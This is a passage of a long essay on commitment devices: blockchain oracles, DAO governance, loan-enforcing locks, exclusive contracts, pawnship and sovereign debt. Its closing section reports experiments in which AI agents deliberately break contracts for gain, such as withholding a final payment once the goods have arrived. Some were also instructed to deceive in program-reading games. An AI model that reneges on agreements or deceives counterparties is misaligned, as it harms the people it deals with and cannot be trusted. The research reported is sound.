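An attacker needs only a majority of the tokens that people actually vote with, and he still owns his tokens afterwards. This weakens the designers' argument that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote would cost more than anyone could win by it. The penalty can also work in his favour. A voter who expects a large holder to win has a reason to vote with him even if the holder is wrong, just as Basu's traders paid the king because they expected everyone else to.

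In March 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No deal existed, but the oracle settled the bet as "yes" after one large token holder cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket called this unprecedented and gave no refunds. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how such markets settle, cites the case. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that a few token holders can decide outcomes when voting power is concentrated or few people vote.

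Honest voters can face a question that has no right answer under the rules. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of a betting contract on the 2024 world blitz chess championship. The contract allowed only one winner, but Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title.

### Who can change the rules

Programmers make mistakes, and nobody can edit a program once it is on the ledger. Developers often get around this by using two programs. The first, known as a proxy, holds the money and passes each request to the second, which contains the rules. Whoever has the administrator's key can switch the proxy to a different second program. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) describes how a thief stole such a key from a project called PAID Network, replaced the rules and created new tokens at will.

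Many contracts have such keys. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined the 500 Ethereum contracts that held the most ether, the network's currency, and found about 2.5 million ether in contracts that showed signs of an administrator's key. The count may be too high because it includes any contract that has recorded a change of owner, regardless of the owner's powers. According to *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (2025), USDC, a token worth one dollar and widely used for payments, is also a proxy. Its issuer, Circle, can freeze the USDC in any account and has done so for accounts under US sanctions. A court could therefore stop an escrow payment in USDC by ordering Circle to freeze the account, which Holden and Malani's scheme is supposed to prevent.

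Some projects replace the single key with a vote. The members of a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, own tokens and use them to vote on the program's rules and money. Holders can lend their votes to delegates. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) measured how the delegated votes were distributed in 52 of these organisations:

| Delegates | Median share of delegated votes |
|---|---|
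| Largest one | 41.6% |
| Largest five | 88.7% |
| Largest ten | 97.8% |

In the median organisation, two delegates together held more than half the votes. These figures show who could control the outcome, but not that large delegates work together. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found a similar pattern, reporting Gini coefficients above 0.94 for voting power in the major organisations it studied. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has equal power and 1 when one person has all of it.

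*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) concludes that the design of these organizations' voting programs adds to the concentration of power. It also notes that token holders can vote to amend the voting rules, so a group that has gained control could change the rules to keep it.

*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. A small group of token holders can vote to change its settings, including trading fees, but they have less power than Alibaba had over its sellers. They can't seize a user's tokens or stop anyone from opening a rival exchange on the same blockchain, and a trader who moves to one doesn't lose years of customer reviews.

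### Rewriting the ledger

In 2016 Ethereum's users overruled a smart contract by changing the ledger. An investment fund called The DAO had collected about a seventh of all ether from thousands of people, who were to vote on how to invest it. In June an attacker found that the fund's program sent out a withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, by requesting further withdrawals before the balance changed. Some people argued that the attacker had done nothing wrong, because the code was the contract and had allowed it.

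In July Ethereum's developers released new software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. About 87% of the votes in an informal poll supported the change, although those votes represented less than 6% of all ether. Most of the network adopted the new version. A minority continued using the old ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the money.

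Holden and Malani write that a court can't reverse a transaction because it doesn't control most of the network. The DAO case shows that the people who run the network can reverse one if enough of them agree. In 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a program that many digital wallets relied on, which froze about 514,000 ether. The owners asked for a similar rescue, but ether holders voted against it in 2018. No judge had to apply the same rule to both cases.

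### What sellers learn from a shared ledger

Cong and He (2019), in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, argue that smart contracts can increase competition and also make collusion easier. Like escrow on Taobao, a smart contract that guarantees a refund helps unknown sellers compete with established firms. But sellers may also learn more about each other from the blockchain's records.

Suppose two shops secretly agree to charge the same high price, and each sells 50 units a month. One month the first shop sells only 30. It can't tell whether the other shop cut its price or fewer customers were buying, and doubts like this tend to break up cartels. But if both shops help to run the ledger that records the sales, the first can see the total. If the total is 60, demand fell, and if it is still 100, the other shop probably cheated. Because each shop knows the other could find out, neither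 cheats, and customers keep paying the high price. To prevent this, Cong and He suggest separating the people who keep the records from those who trade on the ledger.

### Terms that nobody means to enforce

Holden and Malani treat a contract as something that both sides want enforced when they sign. Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, argues that people often use contracts for other purposes. Some couples sign agreements with a financial penalty for infidelity, which many courts won't enforce, to show each other what they expect. Business partners leave terms vague so they can adapt, as Macaulay's manufacturers did. Others have a clear right to sue but choose not to, because the possibility of a lawsuit is enough to start a negotiation.

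Levy's examples also include terms that serve only the stronger side. Landlords put clauses in leases that they know are invalid, and tenants obey because they don't know the clauses are invalid. With a smart lock, a landlord could enforce such a clause even against a tenant who knew it was invalid, until the tenant got a court to stop it.

The code can include a button for waiving a payment, or the seller can send the money back, and these options would cover some of Levy's cases. But the creditor still has to notice the problem and act before the program does, whereas under an ordinary contract he can be lenient by doing nothing.

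Levy accepts that cheap enforcement could help people who can't afford to sue. She also thinks it will hurt poor debtors, because the trouble and expense of collecting a debt give them some time to find the money. Which effect matters more depends on how often poor people are owed money and how often they owe it.

### Solar panels that lock in Uganda

The best evidence on automatic enforcement against poor borrowers comes from a randomised trial in Uganda. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) reports the trial, which was run with Fenix International, then the country's largest seller of home solar systems. Customers paid in small instalments by phone. If they missed a payment, Fenix's system, which did not use a blockchain, locked the battery remotely until they paid again. Fenix also used the locks to secure later loans, so a family that borrowed for school fees could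 lose its light if it fell behind.

In May 2019 the researchers texted 27,081 customers who had paid off their systems, and 3,300 said they were interested in a loan for school fees. The researchers randomly divided these 3,300 people into four groups. One group received no offer. The other three could borrow 300,000 shillings (about $81) after paying a deposit of 50,000, and owed 3,000 a day for 100 days. Fenix told one of these three groups that it would lock their systems if they didn't pay, and did so. It told another that it would not lock them. It told the last group that it would lock them, then told those who accepted the loan that it would not.

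| | Threatened and locked | Threatened, then spared | Never threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the loan | 44% | 46% | 51% |
| Share of the loan repaid after 150 days | 70% | about 61% | 57% |
| Loans fully repaid after 200 days | 66% | about 53% | 47% |

The borrowers whom Fenix threatened with the lock and then spared had accepted the same terms as the first group, so the 9-point gap in the share repaid between the two groups comes from the lock's effect on people who already had the money. The remaining 4 points or so would come from customers who expected trouble paying and turned the loan down, but that difference is too small to be statistically reliable.

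The lock raised the lender's annual return by 38 percentage points in the working paper and by 49 in the published version (Gertler, Green and Wolfram 2024). The locked loans still lost 3.7% a month on average, compared with 6.9% for the others. For the trial, Fenix had made larger loans than usual and accepted customers it would normally have refused. Its earlier school loans, which were smaller and went to better payers, had earned 5.1% a month.

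Families who were offered any of the loans spent about a quarter more per child on school, and enrolment rose from 88% to 91% in a family with three school-age children. The effects were similar in all three groups, so they came from the money rather than the lock. The lock matters because a lender has little reason to offer such loans without it. But the trial doesn't show that a lender could lend profitably to all these families, since the locked loans still lost money.

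The typical household with a locked loan went without its solar power for 50 of the first 200 days, though some may have chosen to skip days when they didn't need it. The typical interest rate was 92% a year, which is high but not unusual for small loans in Uganda. Six months later the researchers found no sign that families had sold belongings to repay or were having more trouble with money. Everyone in the trial had already paid off one solar loan, so the results may not hold for first-time borrowers.

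Gertler and colleagues also built a model in which a stronger lock can leave households worse off overall, even when sellers compete. More people can buy on credit, but those who already could may face higher prices, and a family that can't pay through no fault of its own loses more. Besley and colleagues reached a similar result for land titles. Gertler and colleagues suggest that a moderate lock may be best.

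Fenix's lock has one advantage over a pawned object, which is that a house without electricity is worth nothing to the lender. Fenix, like the captor in Williamson's story, therefore has little reason to provoke a default.

### Cars that won't start in America

American lenders use a similar device in cars, the starter interrupter, which lets them stop the engine from starting when a borrower falls behind. According to Gertler and colleagues, more than two million vehicles have had one. In 2014 *The New York Times* reported on a Las Vegas mother who was three days late with a payment and couldn't start her car to take her feverish daughter to hospital. Levy cites this article among several on the harm these devices cause.

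Szabo foresaw some of this in 1994, when he wrote that the lock should allow for hardship and that disabling a car at 75 miles an hour would be "rude". California now requires some dealers to warn buyers before locking their cars and to let them start the cars for 24 hours in an emergency.

Such reports show that serious harm happens but not how often, because journalists rarely write about borrowers who got a loan and never missed a payment. Manufacturers, who had a financial interest in promoting the devices, said that borrowers got nicer cars, smaller down payments and lower interest rates. No trial like the Ugandan one seems to have compared American borrowers with and without the lock.

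The Ugandan results would be a poor guide to car lockouts anyway, because locking a car can cut off the borrower's income. Suppose a borrower who earns $120 a day needs her car to get to work and misses a $100 payment. After one day without the car, she has lost more than she owed and finds it even harder to pay. A solar lock rarely reduces a family's income, so it can push them to pay without making it harder to do so. A fairer car lock would probably have to wait longer or leave the borrower enough use of the car to get to work.

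### Who holds the key

In the Ugandan trial, the creditor, Fenix, still controlled the lock. It switched the lock off for two groups at the researchers' request, and its staff mistakenly started 16% of the loans on the wrong terms, usually for a couple of weeks. The lock made enforcement cheap, but the creditor now enforced the loans itself, without a judge or bailiff.

The 2006 post *smart contracts expand credit* on Szabo's blog, Unenumerated, welcomed the first starter interrupters as a real version of his idea. A reader worried about the lender's power, and someone, apparently Szabo, replied that existing devices did put "more power than is ideal" in creditors' hands. The reply proposed a lock that the lender could use only if the borrower had actually missed a payment, and that would open permanently after the final payment. To deal with rival creditors, it suggested giving the keys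 to a neutral third party who would follow a court's ruling.

Smart contracts come closer to removing the enforcer. Once the conditions are met, payment is automatic, and on a large blockchain it is very hard for anyone to block it. But someone must still report what happened in the outside world, and someone can often change the rules. Those decisions have moved from judges and payment companies to token holders, developers and the issuers of digital money. These people may be harder to hold responsible than a French notary, who is inspected and can lose their licence. *Smart contracts and transaction costs*, a workshop paper, notes that people on a blockchain often use pseudonyms, which makes it hard for a bad reputation to follow them.

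Researchers could test how much it matters who controls the lock. Lenders could offer the same car loan to all borrowers and randomly assign each one a lock controlled by either the lender or a neutral company. If the neutral lock led to fewer wrongful lockouts and about as much repayment, borrowers would gain at little cost to lenders. If repayment fell sharply, some of the lock's value would come from the lender's freedom to be harsh. For oracles, the public ledger already records both the bets and the votes, so researchers could check how often large UMA holders voted for an outcome that paid them, and how often they won when the facts were against them.

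## Who bears the cost outside the agreement, and whether it can be undone

A neutral keyholder or an honest oracle protects the people who sign a contract, but not outsiders who lose when the signers keep their promises to each other. The small Indian companies that paid more for credit after the tribunals opened were such outsiders, although nobody had meant to harm them. Some agreements, though, are meant to harm an outsider, and both signers want the courts to enforce them.

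### Paying two buyers to shut out a third

Anna, Ben and Carla each own a bakery, and one mill sells flour to all three. Someone wants to open a second mill. Competition would save each baker 6, but the new mill can cover its costs only if at least two of the bakers are free to buy from it. If the second mill doesn't open, the old mill earns 5 from each baker, or 15 in all. (The figures are invented.) The bakers lose more than the old mill gains because they buy less flour when it is expensive.

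Chicago School scholars, who were sceptical of much antitrust law, used this gap to argue that exclusive contracts rarely do harm. They reasoned that no baker would promise not to buy from the new mill for less than 6, and that the old mill would not pay 6 to protect 5. If bakers did sign, the scholars concluded, the contracts must have some other benefit, such as a more reliable supply.

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, pointed out that the old mill doesn't need all three signatures. If Anna and Ben sign, only Carla is left for the new mill, which therefore never opens. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston, who corrected and extended the argument in 2000, stressed how much the old mill gains from being able to offer different buyers different terms:

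| | Nobody signs and the new mill opens | Anna and Ben sign for 6 each |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 |
| Carla | 6 | 0 |
| Old mill | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 15 |

The old mill pays 12 to secure 15. Anna and Ben are as well off as they would have been with competition, and Carla loses 6, though nobody asked her. A court that looked only at whether the signers had agreed freely would find nothing wrong with the contracts.

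If the three bakers could bargain as a group, they would have 18 at stake against the old mill's 15, and the scheme would fail. Rasmusen and colleagues accept that exclusion is unlikely where customers can easily talk to each other, but they note that a seller can make sudden offers that expire before customers have time to confer.

### Signatures that cost almost nothing

The old mill can do even better by visiting the bakers one at a time and telling each what the others have done. If it starts with Anna and she refuses, it can still pay Ben and Carla 6 each and earn 15, so the new mill will stay out anyway. Since refusing gains her nothing, Anna signs for a token payment.

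The old mill now needs only one more signature. If Ben refuses, it will pay Carla 6 to sign, because keeping the new mill out is worth 10 to it in sales to Ben and Carla. Ben can see this, so he also signs for a token payment. Carla can't keep the new mill in business on her own. The old mill earns nearly 15, and the three bakers lose nearly 18 between them, although none of them made a mistake.

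The same reasoning can work even when paying every customer who must sign would cost the seller more than it protects. In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, a seller has 100 customers, earns 10 from each and needs 90 signatures, and each customer would lose 14 by signing away the chance of competition. Paying 90 customers would cost 1,260 to protect 1,000. But once the seller has paid 70 of them, the last 20 signatures would cost only 280 more and protect 300 in profit from the remaining 30 customers. Customers can work out that the seller would buy those last signatures, so none of them can stop it by refusing alone, and even the first 70 sign without being paid.

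Real people don't always reason this far ahead, but laboratory experiments give similar results. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) reports that sellers who approached buyers in sequence shut out the rival significantly more often than sellers who approached them all at once. In a separate experiment, *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009), letting buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely and offers more generous when the seller had to make everyone the same offer. When buyers could talk, sellers who were free to make different offers shut out the rival more often than those who were not. A rule that every buyer must get the same terms may therefore protect Carla better than a chance to phone Anna and Ben.

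The model doesn't apply if the new mill can survive on one customer, because the old mill would then have to sign up everybody and the Chicago argument would hold. Exclusive contracts also have honest uses. A mill that lends Anna an oven can reasonably ask her to buy its flour. But some sellers plainly wanted to shut out a rival. Rasmusen and colleagues cite American court records showing that the aluminium producer Alcoa got electricity companies to promise not to supply its competitors. The *Lorain Journal*, an Ohio newspaper, refused to print advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a rival local radio station.

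Alibaba's demand that sellers stay off other platforms fits the model well, because a shopping site needs many sellers to attract shoppers. A large brand that agreed in return for a good place in the search results may have lost nothing, but shoppers and smaller sellers had fewer sites to choose from.

### People held as security at Old Calabar

Some commitment devices have harmed outsiders far more than Carla was harmed. In the eighteenth century, merchants in Old Calabar, a port in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, sold enslaved people to British ships. A captain would advance cloth, metal and guns to a local merchant, who took them inland and came back weeks or months later with captives. No court had authority over both men, so the merchant left people with the captain as pawns, often members of his own family. If the merchant failed to deliver, the captain could sail away and sell them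 as slaves.

The historians Paul Lovejoy and David Richardson described this system in a 1999 study of the port. Lovejoy and Richardson (2001) show that Europeans relied on pawns to protect their credit in many places along the rest of the coast, and take this as a sign of how far African institutions shaped the slave trade.

Pawns worked as security for the reason Williamson gave. A merchant valued his son far more than the captain could get by selling him, so he had a strong reason to deliver. But while Fenix gains nothing from a dark house in Uganda, the captain could still sell the boy, so the merchants needed protection against him too. At Old Calabar they had Ekpe, a men's society led by the main trading families, which did some of what a European guild did. It could stop all trade with a captain who broke the rules, and it could also make local debtors pay.

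This protection sometimes failed. The historian James Sweet recounts how British captains invited merchants from one part of Old Calabar onto their ships in August 1767, under a promise of safety, and then attacked them. The captains, who had sided with rival merchants in the town, sold some of the survivors, including two members of a leading trading family who got home only seven years later. British ships kept trading at the port afterwards.

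Most of the economic literature judges a deal by whether its two parties end up better off, and by that test pawnship at Old Calabar was a success. Merchants got goods on credit, captains filled their ships faster, and ships took well over 100,000 people from the port during the century. The deals show a surplus only because the test leaves out the people the merchants sold. The pawns also bore the risk of other people's debts, and few of them can have had much choice.

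How much the trade depended on pawns is less clear. Lovejoy and Richardson found that Europeans apparently did not hold them at Bonny, on the Angolan coast, or at Ouidah after 1727. Bonny became a larger slaving port than nearby Old Calabar. In a later study, they attributed this to the power of Bonny's king, who could make local merchants pay their debts. If the captains had stopped taking pawns, they would probably have looked for someone else to enforce debts and continued trading.

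That is roughly what happened on the Gold Coast, now Ghana, after Britain and other countries abolished the Atlantic slave trade. Merchants who dealt in other goods still needed credit. According to Balakrishnan's *Of Debt and Bondage*, they imprisoned debtors' female relatives instead of taking pawns, because the sexual violence women suffered in prison pushed families to repay. When British colonists found how much local credit depended on these prisons, they let them continue and kept no records of them. Abolition had ended one use of people as security, but lenders still wanted security, and they got it by harming other people who had signed nothing.

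### Why a poor arrangement can last

The Gold Coast merchants kept their prisons because the prisons still served them. Other arrangements last even though nearly everyone who uses them would prefer something else, which economists call lock-in. The economic historian Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard, which he thought had survived because typists had learned it and offices bought the machines that typists knew. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur offered a general theory that when each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, a few early accidents can decide which technology wins, even if it isn't the best one.

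The same can happen with an enforcer. Suppose 100 traders all use an old merchants' court. Each gets 10 a year from it, plus 0.1 for every other trader who uses it, since a court is more useful if the people one deals with accept its rulings. Each trader's total is 19.9. A new court would be worth 12 a year, plus the same 0.1 for every other user, so each trader would get 21.9 if everyone moved. But a trader who moved alone would get only 12, so nobody moves, and each misses out on 2 a year. Once 40 had moved, the rest would gain by following.

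Douglass North, whose study of 1688 with Weingast supports much of the optimistic view, used this theory in a 1990 book to explain why poor countries often keep rules that hold them back. Laws are expensive to set up, people learn to work within them, and everyone expects them to last. North added that organisations grow up that profit from the existing rules and spend money and effort on keeping them, which has no counterpart in the keyboard story. Rulers may also keep bad rules because good ones would make taxes harder to collect or because a change would offend their supporters.

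Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought economists had accepted lock-in too easily. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) re-examined the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was faster than QWERTY. Much of that evidence came from a wartime US Navy test that probably involved August Dvorak, the keyboard's inventor. A government test in 1956 found that retraining typists was not worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that an outcome counts as a failure only if somebody could have known about the better option and moved people to it for less than the gain.

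In the court example, the owner of the new court could profit by paying traders to move. Compensating the first trader would take 7.9, the second 7.7, and so on down to 0.1 for the fortieth, or 160 in total. The move is worth 200 a year to the traders, and the owner could collect some of that in fees. If nobody has made this easy profit, Liebowitz and Margolis would suspect that the new court is not better.

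Their objection is strong for keyboards but weaker for law. Nobody can sell traders a new court if the ruler forbids it, or if the old court expels members who go elsewhere, as the diamond club did. The old court could also pay a few traders to stay, as the mill paid Anna and Ben. Merchant guilds are better candidates for lock-in than keyboards because the law often kept their competitors out. Even for guilds, historians have to show that a better arrangement was available and what stopped people from adopting it, since an institution's age alone doesn't prove lock-in.

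### Governments that signed away their taxes

Government debt before 1914 tests both questions because a government's promise to repay binds taxpayers who are not yet born. The optimistic view predicts that if a poor state lets foreign creditors control its revenue in order to borrow, its taxpayers should gain as well as the lenders.

Between 1870 and 1913, powerful states sometimes enforced debts by sending warships to countries that had defaulted or by having foreign officials take over their tax collection. *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2010) found that countries under such a "supersanction" improved their finances and spent no additional time in default, and that the risk of default on their new loans fell sharply. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the extra interest they paid fell by about 8 percentage points.

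The effect is huge, but foreign control may not have caused all of it. Creditors often agreed to reduce the debt when they took over tax collection, and a government that owes less is a safer borrower no matter who collects its taxes.

Both changes happened together in the Ottoman Empire. It began borrowing abroad in 1854 and stopped paying its creditors in 1875 and 1876. In 1881 Sultan Abdulhamid II issued a decree that cut the debt by roughly half. In return he handed over the income from salt and tobacco, and from taxes on stamps, spirits, fish and silk, to a council that mostly represented European bondholders. The new Ottoman Public Debt Administration collected these revenues with several thousand staff of its own, and eventually controlled about a quarter of the state's income.

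The government had paid around 10% on its last loans before the default, and it paid about 5% on most of its borrowing in the decades before 1914. On a loan of 10 million pounds, the lower rate saved 500,000 pounds a year. Interest rates in London moved far less over the same period, so a general fall in rates explains only a small part of the drop.

It is less clear whether taxpayers gained, because much of the new borrowing paid for the army and for guarantees to railway companies. Tobacco farmers certainly lost. In 1883 the council's tobacco revenue passed to the Régie, a company with a monopoly on the domestic trade. Farmers needed its permit to grow tobacco and had to sell the company whatever they did not export. Many smuggled instead, and fights with the company's armed guards killed thousands of people. The farmers had no say in the decree, because the sultan had suspended parliament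 in 1878. The revolutionaries who forced him to restore it in 1908 could not cancel the arrangement.

Foreign creditors' control of Ottoman revenues ended only after the empire collapsed. The Treaty of Lausanne in 1923 divided the debt among the states that replaced the empire, and Turkey took back control of its revenues. It made its last payment in 1954, nearly eighty years after the Ottoman default.

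Other governments also waited decades to recover control. American officials ran the Dominican Republic's customs houses from 1905 and set aside 55% of the receipts for creditors. The United States gave up control only in 1940, having also occupied the country militarily for eight years. In Egypt, a debt commission that European creditors set up in 1876 led within six years to a British occupation, and the last troops left in 1956. The optimistic view is right that foreign control made borrowing cheaper, but it barely accounts for taxpayers who wanted to end the arrangement and whose government could not.

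### How people got out

Legislatures, courts, competitors and wars have all put an end to commitment devices, at very different speeds.

| Arrangement | What ended or loosened it | How long it took | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison for leaving a job in Britain | Parliament repealed the law in 1875 | Over 500 years from the first statute | Many workers had gained the vote |
| British ships' trade in enslaved people, and the pawns that secured it | Parliament banned the trade in 1807 | 20 years from the start of an organised campaign | Mass petitions, with formerly enslaved writers such as Olaudah Equiano among the campaigners |
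| Spain's foreclosure procedure | The EU's highest court ruled for Mohamed Aziz in 2013 | Two years after his eviction | A court that could overrule Spanish law |
| Notaries' lead in Paris mortgages | The Crédit Foncier outgrew them by 1869 | 17 years from its founding | Investors' belief that the state stood behind the bank |
| Alibaba's exclusivity demands | The market regulator fined it in 2021 | Six years | A regulator more powerful than the company |
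| Ottoman debt administration | A peace treaty in 1923 | 42 years | The collapse of the empire |
| The theft from The DAO | Ethereum's users rewrote the ledger in 2016 | About a month | A waiting period in the fund's code, which kept the attacker from spending the money |

In every row, the pressure came from outside the group that was profiting. This fits the pessimists' prediction that people who gain from a device will keep it going. However, the sample is skewed because it leaves out cases such as two firms dropping an escrow service once they trust each other, which produce no lawsuits or written histories.

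Competition is the least disruptive remedy, because customers can leave one at a time without first persuading anyone. But it is rarely enough on its own. Even the Crédit Foncier had a privilege from the state, and no rival can compete with a criminal law or a foreign tax collector. Courts can help a single person without waiting for a majority, but Aziz needed a judge whom Spain's parliament could not overrule. Legislatures can change the rules for everybody at once, usually after the people who lost under the old rules have gained votes.

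This account does not easily explain why New York banned confessions of judgment against businesses from other states, since those businesses had no votes there. But the judgments were on public record in county clerks' files, where journalists could count them, and the ban followed within nine months of the published count. No such count was possible for the women in the Gold Coast's prisons.

Undoing an arrangement rarely reverses the losses it caused. Ethereum's investors recovered their money because it was still in one place. Aziz had already lost his home, and the treaty of 1923 did nothing for the families of dead tobacco smugglers. Undoing a deal quickly therefore matters a great deal to the people outside it, but making that possible conflicts with the purpose of a commitment device. If the sultan could have taken back the salt tax whenever he liked, lenders would not have lent to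 him at only 5%.

One compromise is to let a party leave if it fully compensates the other side. From 1705, Parliament could end the Bank of England's 1694 charter with a year's notice, provided it first repaid what the Bank had lent. This protected the lenders, and Parliament could use its right to end the charter as leverage whenever it wanted more credit. Outsiders had no such leverage when Parliament, as part of a 1708 deal to extend the charter, barred any other bank in England with more than six partners from issuing notes. The ban kept English banks outside London small and fragile. Parliament relaxed it in 1826, after dozens of these banks had failed in a panic.

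## How AI-enforced agreements work and what experiments have found

Unlike a smart contract, an AI system can read terms in plain English, so it can do some of the work of a judge or a lawyer. AI agents now also make some of the deals, which raises the same problem as at medieval fairs, because an agent has no lasting reputation to protect. The person or company behind the agent may be liable, but, as on Taobao, a small order is rarely worth a lawsuit.

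### Whether agents keep their word

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) tested how AI agents behave when nothing enforces a contract. In the main version of their ContractSim simulation, a caterer and a customer agree on dishes, prices, deliveries and payments in ordinary language. They then carry out the contract over eleven weeks, with the customer paying in some weeks and the caterer cooking in others. Ingredients can spoil or become more expensive. After signing, the two can't communicate or renegotiate.

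The researchers tested three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, and told them simply to maximise their own payoff. To measure promise-keeping separately from negotiation, they gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a partner program that kept its side of the contract until the model broke it. The models broke the contract without provocation in 16% to 90% of episodes, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment once it had all the food, and ended up with about 6% more than a customer who followed the contract.

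The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. A preliminary analysis of their written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' breaches as deliberate. Some of the suppliers' breaches resemble the cancellations that the manufacturers in Macaulay's study tolerated. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 caterer stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients. A human caterer would probably have phoned the customer to ask for better terms, but the game did not allow that.

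Breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of episodes when the researchers instructed the models not to break a contract first, or gave them incentives such as the prospect of dealing with the same partner again. Under either approach, customers' payoffs fell towards those of a program that kept its contracts, and suppliers' payoffs fell well below that level. An instruction is also a poor commitment device, because the person who gives it would profit from a breach and the other side can't see the instruction.

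Strict enforcement would have held the models to their bad contracts as well as their good ones. When the models negotiated their own terms, 159 of 162 talks ended in agreement, but about 15% of the contracts were not good for both sides. The models did worst when prices and losses were hardest to predict, and they did not include clauses for bad weeks unless the researchers prompted them to.

### An AI judge against code

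In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to enforce such agreements. In their game, CT-Bench, a red player and a blue player cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour, and each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour and two green ones. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and one who doesn't scores nothing.

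A player whose way is blocked by squares of the other colour needs the other player to pay for those steps. The players can promise to do this for each other, but in the basic game nothing holds them to it, and on average they failed to honour 32% of such promises when the time came. In other versions, they could negotiate one of three contracts before the first move:

- **Squares, in code.** The players agree who will pay for which squares. An AI model turns the agreement into a list, both players approve it, and the game takes the chips automatically. A player who can't pay scores zero.
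- **Squares, in plain language.** The players' conversation is itself the contract. Before every move, an AI judge reads it and decides whether it covers that square.
- **Points, in code.** The players agree to hand over up to 20 points if they reach the goal, and the game transfers them at the end.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards.

| Contract | Both players reached the goal | Joint score as a share of the maximum |
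|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% |
| Points, in code | 62% | 78% |
| Squares, in plain language | 57% | 75% |
| Squares, in code | 79% | 89% |

The poor result for plain-language contracts seems to have come from the players, not the AI judge. The judge made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, each time by confusing a square with one nearby, though this count would not include moves it wrongly refused. On the 20 boards where each player needed the other's help, both finished 46% of the time with a plain-language contract and 61% without any contract. The two players needed help with four squares in all, but the contracts covered only about 2.6, so they had to make further deals along the way. Players with plain-language contracts made half as many of these deals as players with coded ones. When they turned one down, they nearly always cited the contract they already had.

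### Who gained on the unequal boards

On 40 of the boards, only the red player could finish alone. With coded contracts for squares, blue's average reward was 68% higher than without a contract, while red's did not change significantly. This appears to strongly support the view that enforceable promises protect the weaker party.

The bargaining formula from the first section predicts a different outcome. A player who takes a shortest route scores 70. If red can do that alone and blue can't, helping blue finish adds another 70, and an even split of that gain should give red 105 and blue 35. The models' results were far from this, and both players beat what they could have scored alone on only 6% of the unequal boards. About half of these contracts gave each side the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't work out how to use red's position to get better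 terms, and so defaulted to balanced deals. If that is right, blue did well partly because red bargained badly.

Points are easier to bargain over than squares, and red used its position when bargaining over them. In 39% of boards, the contract gave points to only one player. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out a net 7.4 points ahead on average. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, red's net gain from the contract was 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and 5.1 when they couldn't. Schelling's negotiators needed the other side to see their commitments, but here the stronger player could also see how badly the weaker one needed a deal.

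Several features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to real bargaining. Red always opened the talks, and the opening player got about 60% of the points even on boards where neither side had an advantage, so some of red's success may come from speaking first. Each model also played a copy of itself, so the two sides were equally skilled, whereas a shopper's cheap agent may face a company's much better one. The models were old by the standards of late 2026 (GPT-4.1, for instance, came out in April 2025), and newer ones may be less generous to blue. Finally, the players met only once, so the experiment didn't test whether a contract leaves the weaker side worse placed at renewal.

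### Programs that read each other

Both of the coded contracts need a game master to move the chips and points. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how two parties can sometimes do without one. Each writes a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them, and each program can read the other before it acts. Suppose that both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat, and that a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim nothing. Both submit this program:

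*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the texts differ, so the other program cheats and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once and have no court to enforce a deal or reputation to protect.

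Tennenholtz also proved that the same method can support many other outcomes, including very unequal ones. Under one such shared text, Anna would always cooperate and Ben would cheat 60% of the time, giving Anna an average of 1.2 and Ben 4.2. Anna would still submit it, because any other program would get her 1 at most. The programs enforce the deal but don't determine its terms, so a player who can insist on a text has much the same advantage as Schelling's buyer with her bet.

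Conditional promises can also hurt outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. A shop that cuts its price wins no customers, because the others match it automatically. All of them can therefore charge what a monopolist would.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile, since an extra comma in one copy would end the cooperation. An agent that understood the other program would not need an exact match. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every other name in the code was also scrambled. Programs that made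 random choices were harder to predict. In a second experiment, models wrote programs to play each other. Models instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

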